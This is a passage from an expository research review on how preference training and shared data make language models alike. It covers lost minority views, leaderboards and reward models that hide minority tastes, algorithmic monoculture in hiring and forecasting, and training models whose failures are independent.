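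### How a uniform group hides its likeness

For example, suppose models A, B and C learned from the same source, and all three miss the same 20 questions on a 100-question test. Nine unrelated models also score 80% on average, but each has an 80% chance of getting any given question right.

If we estimate difficulty from A, B and C alone, the 20 questions look impossible and the other 80 look trivial. The baseline then predicts that A and B will agree on every question. They do, so their agreement does not exceed the baseline.

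With the nine unrelated models added, about 60% of all 12 models now get each of the 20 questions right, and about 85% get each of the others right. Two independent models would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the first group and 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the second, or 70% overall.

| How we set the baseline for A and B | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 68% | 100% | 32 points |
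| Difficulty estimated from A, B and C | 100% | 100% | None |
| Difficulty estimated from all 12 models | 70% | 100% | 30 points |

A and B gave exactly the same answers throughout. Only the baseline changed.

Jo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. OpenAI's models from HELM showed almost no excess likeness when analyzed alone, but their likeness became visible as the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers repeated the test with 57 simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The 40 programs of one type seemed independent until the analysis included programs of other types.

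A more elaborate baseline doesn't solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible one can explain any pattern of agreement without any dependence between the models. Researchers therefore have to decide what the baseline should be allowed to explain. Those studying convergence want to detect agreement caused by a shared training source, but usually not agreement caused by hard questions. Jo and colleagues recommend using theory to choose the models and several plausible baselines, and investigating any differences between the results.

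Jo and colleagues followed this advice by giving each model two kinds of ability instead of one. The models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which are mostly open, then fell into two groups. These groups matched the models' origins, including who contributed them and which family they belonged to, better than they matched a split between math and reading ability, which the scores by subject didn't support. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models have some excess likeness. For the HELM models, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too uniform for the method to reveal their likeness.

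### Where the likeness comes from

None of these studies traces the models' similarity to preference data. Jiang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear and leave a causal analysis to later work. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the strength of the evidence for similarity, not its cause. Kim and colleagues found that a model's developer, architecture, size and accuracy together account for about a third of the variation in shared errors on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but they had no information on which models used the same preference pairs. The family groups that Jo and colleagues found could come from shared weights, pretraining data or any later stage of training.

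One result does fit the idea that leading models influence the others. Jiang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's online Qwen models tended to be unusually similar to models from other families. GPT models have judged many preference datasets and Qwen models have written many of the chosen answers, so other models might have learned from them through this data. But those models could also have been trained directly on GPT and Qwen answers, or on web text that contained them during pretraining. GPT and Qwen models might also give the most typical answers, which would make them similar to other models without influencing them.

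Measuring the same models at each stage of training would help separate these explanations. Jiang and colleagues plan to test base models, which have had no preference training. If two base models already write "time is a river" equally often, preference data can't have created that similarity. For the fully open models, researchers could also measure diversity between models just before and just after DPO, as Karouzos and colleagues did for diversity within each Olmo 3 model. A drop at that stage would suggest that preference training makes models more alike, though only a comparison with blind labels could show whether the leading model's standing contributed.

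## What happens to minority behaviors

Models can become more alike without users losing anything of value, because some of the answers that disappear are mistakes. The fifth claim is that users also lose minority behaviors, which are rare but acceptable answers. To test this claim, researchers have to find out which answers have disappeared, whether people can still get them, and whether they were worth keeping.

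### Four kinds of loss

| What happens to the rare answer | Illustration | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| It appears less often by default | A model that sometimes replied in Scots now uses standard English unless asked | Ask a plain question many times |
| Users can't get it even on request | A model told to put duty to the group first still argues for individual choice | Ask for the answer explicitly |
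| It survives, but in no widely used model | One obscure model still offers a geometric proof, while the popular ones all use algebra | Ask many models and count their users |
| It was an error | A model stops treating Denver as one of the three largest US cities | Compare the answer with the facts |

Most measurements of variety use plain prompts, so they detect only whether a behavior has disappeared from models' default answers. They can also miss how few people see a behavior that survives in some models. For example, if 5% of models offer the geometric proof but only one user in a thousand uses those models, at most 0.1% of users will see it. Schaeffer and colleagues found many rare metaphors for time in their pooled answers, but the pool did not reflect how many people used each model.

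### Training a model toward one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training that makes a view rarer also makes it harder to get on request. They used nearly 3,000 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe cultural differences, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one toward each side.

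In the main runs, every training example favored the same side by design, whereas developers of released models usually combine many goals. The results therefore show what one-sided training can do to a model, not what has happened to models in use.

The team applied supervised fine-tuning to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4. They also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They set aside all the questions about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing.

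There were three tests. In the default test, the model simply chose between the two options. In the second, the prompt described one side's principle and firmly instructed the model to follow it. In the recognition test, the model only had to identify which option fitted the principle. To pass either of the last two tests, a model had to get both sides of a question right, so one that always chose the same side would score zero.

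| Llama 3.1, average of twelve copies | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After retraining on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which option fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The effect carried over to new topics. On the work and family questions, the fine-tuned copies chose the trained side 99% of the time and took either side on request for only 1% of them.

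With DPO, the model's default became almost completely one-sided at every penalty weight (β), but its ability to follow either side depended on the weight. GPT-4.1 mini could still follow either side on more than 80% of questions when β was 2, but on fewer than 25% when β was 0.05, which is within the usual range. A developer can therefore narrow a model's default without making it unable to follow other views.

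Some disagreement in the labels did little to protect minority behaviors. In the RLHF runs with the weakest penalty, the Llama model chose the trained side 92% of the time when all the labels favored it and 93% when a quarter favored the opposite side. When 45% favored the opposite side, the model still chose the trained side 70% of the time, as expected given that preference training tends to amplify majorities.

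### Lost knowledge or a habit of answering?

When a copy failed to follow the opposite view, it usually also failed to recognize which option fit that view. It rarely recognized the right option without choosing it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned Llama copies only on recognition questions, covering both sides. A few training steps restored most of their ability to follow either view, but most copies kept their one-sided default.

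The quick recovery suggests that the first round of training made the knowledge hard to use but did not erase it. The free-text answers support this. When the team removed the two options and asked the copies to argue for the opposite view in their own words, a judge model rated the answers 5.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view, down from 6.3 before training. Copies that almost never picked the opposite option could still argue for it, though less firmly, so much of the collapse on multiple-choice questions may have been a habit of picking one kind of option.

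The recovery is limited evidence. The recognition questions were worded much like the test requests, so the copies may have improved partly because the prompts were familiar. One of the twelve also lost most of its trained default, choosing the trained side only 35% of the time. The team ran each setting only once.

The loss was smaller on political survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The share of questions on which the Llama model could follow either side fell from 46% to 31%. Retraining on recognition raised the share to 66%.

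A leading model's answers would have a similar effect on another model only on issues where the leader consistently took one side and the model that wrote the rejected answers took the other, which is probably uncommon. The rate at which Olmo 3 gave in to users rose from 12% to 32% after DPO, a large change but much smaller than the near-total shift in these experiments.

### Setting a target for each view

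Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep minority views in a model's default answers. The developer decides how often each view should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from that mix. If w is the weight of the new penalty, each view's share of the answers becomes proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(β/(β + w)) × (target share)^(w/(β + w)).

In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred answer A, and ordinary training with β at 0.1 made the model give A 98% of the time. Suppose A and B express different views and the developer sets a 60/40 target. A's share falls to 90% when the penalty's weight, w, is 0.1, and to 68% when w is 0.9. The penalty affects only the mix of views, so among answers that express the same view, training still favors the best ones as strongly as before.

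Soft Preference Learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, takes the split between answers from the preference labels. Here the developer chooses the split, so a view can keep a share of the answers even if every label favors a different one. The drawback is that someone has to decide which views deserve a share and how large each share should be.

In the practical version, called stance-distribution matching, a judge model decides which prompts involve the chosen value and rates the stance of eight answers to each one. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge. The method pools these ratings across prompts before comparing them with the target, so a model could meet the target even if it gave a one-sided answer to every question, as long as the side varied between questions.

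There have been only two trial runs, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, a reward pushed the model toward valuing achievement, while the target was an even split on whether to accept hierarchy. The share of answers favoring achievement rose from 43% early in training to 97%, and the divergence between the model's stances on hierarchy and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers. The team left open whether models trained this way can still follow each view on request.

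### When a narrow default is acceptable

Alignment is meant to narrow a model's behavior to some extent. Developers use preference training to make good answers reliable and bad ones rare, and a model that gave every possible view in proportion would often be less useful. Dierking and colleagues accept this, and give the example that an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default, as long as it switches when it learns that the user is vegan. By this standard, the loss of a behavior from a model's defaults matters little if users can restore it.

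There is evidence that lost minority behaviors can often be recovered. DPO with a large β left GPT-4.1 mini flexible, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers from released models just by rewording the prompt. If most losses are recoverable, the fifth claim is much weaker than measurements of default answers suggest.

But users can request only what they know about. A vegan knows to ask for a vegan recipe, but a student who has seen only algebraic proofs may not know that a geometric one exists. If the model never offers a geometric proof by default, that student will probably never get one from it.

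If a leading model gives minority views only on request, models that learn from it could also become less able to give those views even when asked. The leading model usually writes preference answers to ordinary prompts, which don't ask for minority views, so a model trained on those answers would have few examples of them. No one seems to have tested this, but a test would be fairly simple to add to an experiment that compares leader labels with blind ones.

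### How averages hide a minority

Developers can protect minority tastes only if those tastes show up in their data. If half of readers rate a poem 5 out of 5 and the other half rate it 1, it averages 3, the same as a poem that everyone rates 3. A reward model trained on averages would learn to give both poems the same score.

Small panels of annotators also hide disagreement. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer B to answer A. Three randomly chosen annotators will all pick A about 34% of the time (0.7³), making the preference look unanimous. HelpSteer3's panels have three to five people each.

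Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each item in part of Infinity-Chat, the collection of open-ended questions used in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers. They then measured how well the scores from reward models and judge models correlated with people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores put the answers in the same order as people did, and 0 would mean no relation.

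| Answers included | Reward models | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 60 that divided people most | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| The 30 that divided people most | About 0 | 0.07 |

The scores seem to be least reliable where people disagree most, but this result depends on the measure of disagreement. The table uses entropy, which is highest when people spread their ratings evenly over the scale. When the researchers instead counted how many people gave a rating other than the most common one, the reward models scored 0.38 on the 30 most disputed answers, slightly better than on the full set.

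The drop may also have a statistical cause. Answers that split people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale. If the averages are all close together, small errors can change their order, and the correlation falls even if the reward model's errors are no larger than usual. Thirty answers are also too few for a precise estimate.

Even a high correlation would show only that a reward model predicts the average well. To learn whether it serves a minority, researchers would have to compare its scores with the ratings of people who share a particular taste. Infinity-Chat has enough ratings per answer to begin this comparison, though its raters all spoke English as their first language and nearly three quarters came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

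### Several rankings inside one model

A single score can also hide variety within a model. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Together these choices look irrational, although each ranking is consistent.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for hidden rankings of this kind in seven open models. The models repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks, which included judging jokes and choosing whom a runaway car should hit. The team then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings to the choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking.

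They applied the same method to human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on the runaway-car dilemma. The ranking with the most weight, 59%, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors, executives and other law-abiding, high-status people at the expense of children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15%. These weights describe choices, so one person may have used more than one ranking.

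Gemma 4 31B's choices fit a single ranking, which has a correlation of 0.68 with the most common human ranking. A developer who compared the two would think Gemma well aligned and might not notice that the 26% view was missing. Some people would call its absence an improvement, because they don't think status should decide who lives. The data can't show whether a missing moral view was acceptable or an error. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare Gemma before and after preference training, so its single ranking may have another cause.

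A model's different rankings may reflect different errors rather than different points of view. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of US cities, rankings with 41% of the weight put Denver third, almost level with New York, while its dominant ranking put Denver 41st. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Training that removed the minority rankings would eliminate one error but leave the model consistently ranking Denver too low.

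The number of rankings is uncertain too. In tests on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five, and its estimate for DeepSeek-R1's moral choices was 4.9 rankings. Nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models.

### A leaderboard that fails 40% of its users

Leaderboards average over people in a similar way. In a hypothetical example from *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Each model wins 60% of its comparisons with any model the majority ranks below it, so the usual Bradley–Terry ranking puts a, b and c at the top, even though 40% of users consider them the three worst.

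Collecting more votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population in which every pair of models gets the same percentages as in the first, but every user's favorite is a, b or c. The top three serve that population well. A ranking based only on vote totals would be the same for both populations. To distinguish them, a ranking method would have to take into account which votes came from the same person.

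A list of the top k models meets a proposed standard called local stability if, for every model left off, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the example, the list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the 33% allowed. Replacing c with f makes the list meet the standard, because every user then has a favorite on it.

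Their method provably comes within a constant factor of this standard, but the constant is large: about 16 for a single list and about 64 for a full ranking that has to work at every length. For a list of ten models, the first guarantee has no effect because it only limits the dissatisfied group to about 160% of users. In simulations, however, the method's rankings met the original standard at every length.

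The main drawback is the number of votes needed from each person, which grows roughly in proportion to k. The site also has to choose the pairs based on earlier votes. The method therefore can't be applied to votes that Arena has already collected.

To test whether the usual ranking fails in practice, the team used 140,000 Arena votes to simulate users in 20 groups, one for each type of prompt. When users within each group had very similar tastes, the ranking didn't meet the standard for the top four and top five models. When their tastes varied a lot, it met the standard for top lists of every length. The groups represented types of task, so the simulation doesn't show that Arena fails any particular community of people.

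Such a failure could affect preference data even if every label were fair. In the six-model example, a developer who collected answers only from the top three models would have none from f, the favorite of 40% of users, so judges couldn't choose f's answers.

### Votes in French

A single ranking can miss the preferences of small groups, such as speakers of a less common language. According to Termignon and colleagues, French accounted for only 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public dataset from the team that started Arena. Suppose French speakers cast 1.5% of the votes and prefer model B to model A 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers A 55% of the time. Model A would still win 54.5% of all votes, so the overall result would barely reflect the French speakers' preference.

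About 89% of the prompts on compar:IA, the French government's arena, are in French, so a preference like this would decide the result there. People had entered more than 600,000 prompts by February 2026. The team is extending the site to other European languages, starting with Danish, and hopes to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. As of February 2026, Danish had only 1,240 prompts.

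A separate arena still has the same problem on a smaller scale. The site publishes a single Bradley–Terry ranking, which can hide the preferences of a minority of French speakers just as Arena's can hide those of French speakers as a whole. The site requires no account and records nothing about users' age, job or region. That protects privacy and encourages people to take part, but it prevents researchers from checking which groups disagree. The site also keeps only short-term session identifiers, which would make it hard to gather the many votes per person that local stability requires.

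The voters aren't typical of French speakers either. They choose to take part, and many use the site in schools and universities. Because the team may publish any prompt, people are reluctant to enter confidential questions from work. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that the site's presentation encourages more questions about French culture than people would normally ask.

The votes can change models only if developers train on them. In October 2025 the team surveyed people who had requested the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied said they had used it for training. Even then, voters can choose only between the answers they are shown. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that answers from a single model are more alike than answers from different people in every language tested, and that the same is true of answers from different models, except in Basque.

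## Whether similar models make the whole system fragile

When one model gives a wrong answer, another may still get it right, unless the two are so alike that they fail on the same requests. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of requests. Their failures could be independent, or the models could be identical. In an intermediate case, they could act as one model on half of the requests and independently on the rest.

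| | Independent | Half and half | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% |
| At least two fail | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 27.1% | 18.6% | 10% |

The average number of failures per request is 0.3 in every column. Similarity between the models changes only how the failures cluster, and whether that does harm depends on the task. If three models check a program for the same dangerous bug, only one has to catch it, and identical models all miss it a hundred times as often as independent ones. If three models each handle one step of an insurance claim and any mistake ruins it, identical models ruin 10% of claims, while independent ones ruin 27%.

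### When a better shared algorithm lowers quality

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an accurate algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even in normal times. A common argument against monoculture, drawn from farming, assumes that sharing helps in normal times and does harm only when something unexpected happens, as when one disease destroys every field planted with the same variety.

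In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. In the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.465 for the algorithm. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

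| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.6 | 61.7 |

Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both choose it, each gets 61.7, less than the 62.1 it would get if the algorithm did not exist.

The loss comes from the second hire. A firm that hires second from a shared ranking gets the runner-up, who is worth 50 on average. When both firms use their own evaluators, the second hire is worth 52.7, because a second ranking can correct a mistake in the first, such as overlooking the best candidate.

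Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The model also assumes that both firms value candidates identically, that their evaluators' errors are independent, and that candidates accept any offer.

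The effect can be small. In the example, each firm loses 0.4 points, and only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59% and 61% of the time. Just below that range, one firm would keep its own evaluator, and above it, both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, and no firm would gain by switching, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. In the proof, either firms that chose earlier have already hired at least half of the value in the best arrangement, or at least half is still available to firms that switch. In the second case, the firms must already be doing at least that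 well, or some would switch.

The guarantee requires every ranking to be more likely to order a pair of candidates correctly than incorrectly. If rankings can violate this condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. A guarantee of half is also inadequate where mistakes are serious, although typical losses may be much smaller.

### The objections to monoculture, and what they leave

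Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the usual case against monoculture is weaker than it looks. Raghavan helped start the debate as a co-author of the 2021 hiring paper, so the new paper is partly a reassessment.

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that it can shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out either way. Separate algorithms can also leave someone without a job, even if none of them ranks that person low. If 90 algorithms all ranked the same person second, and each ranked a different person first, the person ranked second would get nothing. So a whole group isn't necessarily more likely to miss out under one biased algorithm than under 90 separate ones, even though all 90 are unlikely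 to share the bias.

Whether a shared algorithm or a mixture is more likely to exclude a whole group therefore depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture may not. If no algorithm does, only a mixture could exclude a group.

Real screening data show some of the pattern critics fear. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 3 million applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance predicts. If ten independent algorithms were each equally likely to reject any applicant, each would have to reject 72% of applicants to produce that figure. But some people are weak candidates for all ten positions and would do badly under independent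 algorithms too, just as hard questions make unrelated models fail together. The figure also covers only recommendations, so it doesn't show how many people ended up without a job.

Two other objections concern what applicants can do to improve their chances. A single algorithm might prevent them from learning from one rejection and doing better elsewhere. It might also be easier to game, because everyone has the same target. Hedden and Raghavan find considerations on both sides. A shared algorithm can take new qualifications into account, and sending out many applications mostly helps people with time and money. Gaming can also work when firms use different algorithms, because a candidate can concentrate on one firm's.

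They concede more to the objection that many algorithms have more information than one. They simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, with algorithms that were equally accurate but made independent errors. Separate algorithms chose better candidates than a single shared one, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did slightly better still. In their view, then, the problem is too little information, and a single system could in principle combine all the information the separate ones have.

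Pooling the judgment of every hiring manager may be impossible in practice, because someone would have to ask them all, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that real algorithms often make similar errors because they learn from overlapping data, which reduces the benefit of keeping them separate.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose a good restaurant has a bad first week. If everyone follows the same record of past visits, they all stop going, and nobody finds out that the week was unusual. If several groups keep separate records, as in Music Lab's separate worlds, the restaurant may do well in at least one. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate records are more likely to reveal which of two options is better. They reply that real platforms deliberately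 test less popular options, and that a few customers with unusual tastes can supply the missing information.

Much of their defense depends on scarcity. A firm can't hire someone who has already taken another job, so even firms that rank candidates identically have to try different people. They acknowledge that this limit doesn't apply everywhere, since every film award could go to the same actor, for example. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

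A language model's answers are more like awards than jobs, because a model that gives one user a wrong answer can still give it to a million others. The argument that the same number of people lose out either way therefore fails for chatbots. The argument about pooled information still applies, since a service that combined several different models could preserve much of the information in each one.

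### Three models, one forecast

The best argument for diversity is that independent errors cancel out when people combine several opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether language models' errors cancel out this way. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

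With that correlation, averaging the three models reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2). The result changed little when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

The correlation overstates how alike the models are, though. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. Suppose two people know nothing and guess independently, with guesses that typically vary by 20 percentage points around 50%. If half of the questions resolve as yes, their errors will have a correlation of

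0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2²) = 0.86.

They would look more alike than the three models. Spiro compares 0.77 with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A fairer baseline would be the errors of individual people on the same 568 questions.

All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they are alike. Averaging the estimates of similar models would not remove this shared error, no matter how many were included.

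Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they were also moving toward the truth. After Spiro accounted for that, a 10-point gap between the models and the human forecast was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points toward the models, which could have been due to chance. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small.

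Metaculus users are also an unusually hard group to influence, since their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. Before ChatGPT was released, they tended to overestimate "yes" on the same topics as the models. This comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models learned some of their errors from human writing. Models from different companies could then share those errors without any influence from a leading model.

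### Similar code and hidden data

With code, unlike forecasts, researchers can compare how people write a solution with which solution they choose. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analyzed 61,565 programs from 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from data. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, a period that includes the arrival of AI coding assistants.

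Many programs set a "seed", a number that makes their random steps repeatable, and nearly any number will do. The share of these programs that used 42 as the seed, a joke from a comic novel, rose from about 42% at ChatGPT's release to 92% in May 2026.

The text of contestants' programs became more alike, especially variable names and the code for loading and plotting data, but Burtch found no significant convergence in the methods they used. This is probably because people tell the assistant which method they want and leave the routine details to it. The result may not apply where people also let the assistant choose the method, or where they have less incentive than contestants to be different. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar methods, so methods may have converged to some extent.

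Kaggle contests also offer a test of fragility. During a contest, teams see their scores on one part of the test data, but a hidden part decides the final ranking. A method that fits the visible part too closely does worse on the hidden part. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores fell further on the hidden data when the published programs were more alike. Burtch measured the fall only among teams that had published no code, so the programs used to measure similarity were not also used to measure the fall.

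Severe falls were about twice as common in the most uniform contests, but a typical uniform contest did no worse than a typical diverse one. Shared failure would produce this pattern, because it would usually have little effect and occasionally a large one. The pattern doesn't show that uniformity caused the falls, because some tasks may both limit the choice of methods and make overfitting easier. It also doesn't show that AI increased the risk, since nearly all the variation in uniformity was between contests rather than over time.

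### Freight markets that correct themselves

Whether a shared preference does lasting damage can depend on what happens after everyone acts on it. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 shippers chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days, with a language model making each shipper's choices. Every company could carry only a limited load each day and raised its price when it had to turn customers away.

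With an OpenAI model in charge, the three most popular companies received 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, the top three had 42%, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random. When a popular company was full, shippers had to try others, including new ones without any ratings. Slowing the price changes delayed the initial favorite's decline but didn't prevent it, so the decline was mostly due to the capacity limits.

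The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month and halved shippers' gains. Complete uniformity was worse. When Ezaki and colleagues had all 50 shippers follow one fixed scoring rule, only 23% of loads got a truck, compared with about 90% under the language models.

The researchers also tested ways to avoid the crowding. Showing each company's remaining capacity reduced the top three's final share from 46% to 29% and doubled shippers' gains. Dividing the shippers among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no clear effect, probably because the three models tended to prefer the same company, but with only five runs they could have missed a modest benefit. Buying from several AI companies may therefore add little variety if their models have similar preferences.

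Unlike space on a truck, a chatbot's answer does not run out as more people use it. If many people receive the same bad advice, nothing necessarily pushes the next person toward a different model. Prices and capacity limits could still restrain some shared choices, such as many people booking the same hotel, but they would not stop a shared factual error from spreading.

### How one flaw could reach many open models

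For open models, the clearest risk is a flaw in something that many developers reuse. Suppose any preference dataset has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that training passes on. If ten developers use ten separate datasets, the chance that at least one model has such a flaw is about 40%, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they all use the same dataset, the chance of any flaw falls to 5%, but a flaw would then affect every model, and users couldn't avoid it by switching among them.

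Training on preference pairs from two Qwen3 models made Olmo 3 abandon correct answers much more often, which is a realistic example of such a flaw. SmolLM3 was trained on pairs written by the same two models, so researchers could test it for the same problem. A popular model's many derivatives can also inherit a flaw through its weights, though further training may remove it from some.

Sharing also has advantages, since many teams can inspect a popular public dataset and one correction can help them all. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. But correcting a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, and people who downloaded the old weights may keep using them.

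A flawed judge can spread errors as a flawed dataset does, and it can also fail to catch them. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its answers and a second model checks them. If the checker misses 10% of the mistakes, 1% of all answers contain an uncaught mistake. If the two models share a blind spot that covers half of the mistakes, the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so the share of answers with an uncaught mistake rises to 5.5%. Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models similar to themselves, which makes this a practical concern. Similarity is also a security concern, because a weakness that many models share can expose them all at once.

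The studies of forecasting, contests and freight show that shared errors and choices can matter. But none of them tested models that differed only in their preference data, so we can't tell from them how much of the risk comes from training on a leading model's answers.

### Training models that fail separately

Developers might be able to keep their models accurate while making them less likely to fail together. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models to answer yes-or-no questions such that they rarely all make the same mistake.

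Whether similar models make the whole system fragile depends on where their mistakes come from. Some come from gaps in the data. Suppose a small group makes up one in every 1,000 examples, and a model can't make correct predictions about its members unless the training data includes at least one of them. A random dataset of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 examples and 0.7% with 5,000. If the group is missing, training ten models on the data instead of one doesn't help, because the data lacks the necessary information. Cohen and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid this problem in general, so only more data can reduce the risk.

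Other mistakes come from random choices during training, such as the model's starting weights. Retraining with new random choices can correct these mistakes. This works reliably if training is nearly replicable, meaning that the same random choices give the same answer even with a different sample of data. Such training can still produce models that differ, because if the data hardly affect the answer, the random choices must decide it. Each new set of choices is therefore another chance to get the answer right.

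Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about a case, and ρ the chance that two runs with the same random choices but different samples disagree about it. As long as q is below one half, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. The difficulty is that making training this consistent takes a great deal of data. Reducing ρ to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as much.

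Dividing the data is usually more practical. If a developer has enough for three full training sets and each model is wrong about a case 10% of the time, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. Even when the total amount of data is fixed, two models trained on separate halves can have a better guarantee against both failing than a single model trained on all of it has against failing. That result assumes that the labels are correct and that the model can learn the right rule. Preference labels don't fit the assumption of correct labels well, since raters often disagree.

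A shared base model weakens the protection. Suppose that on some case, models built on half of all possible bases have a 20% chance of error and models built on the other half have none, so the average is 10%. Three models built on independently chosen bases are all wrong 0.1% of the time. If they share one randomly chosen base, they are all wrong 0.4% of the time (half of 0.2³). Separate preference data would therefore not make the errors of several Qwen derivatives fully independent.

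Cohen and colleagues leave ranking and text generation to later work, so applying their results to open models takes some inference. The closest match is a reward model, which in effect makes a yes-or-no prediction about whether one answer is better than another. A developer could divide 100,000 preference pairs among three reward models and look more closely at any pair on which they disagree.

If a developer splits a preference dataset into thirds and trains a reward model on each, chance errors in the labels will differ between the thirds, but a bias in the labeling rule will remain in all of them. For example, if every label in the original set favors the same leading model, so does every label in each third. To keep that bias from reaching all three reward models, the developer would need labels from different sources, such as people who judge the answers without knowing which model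 wrote them.
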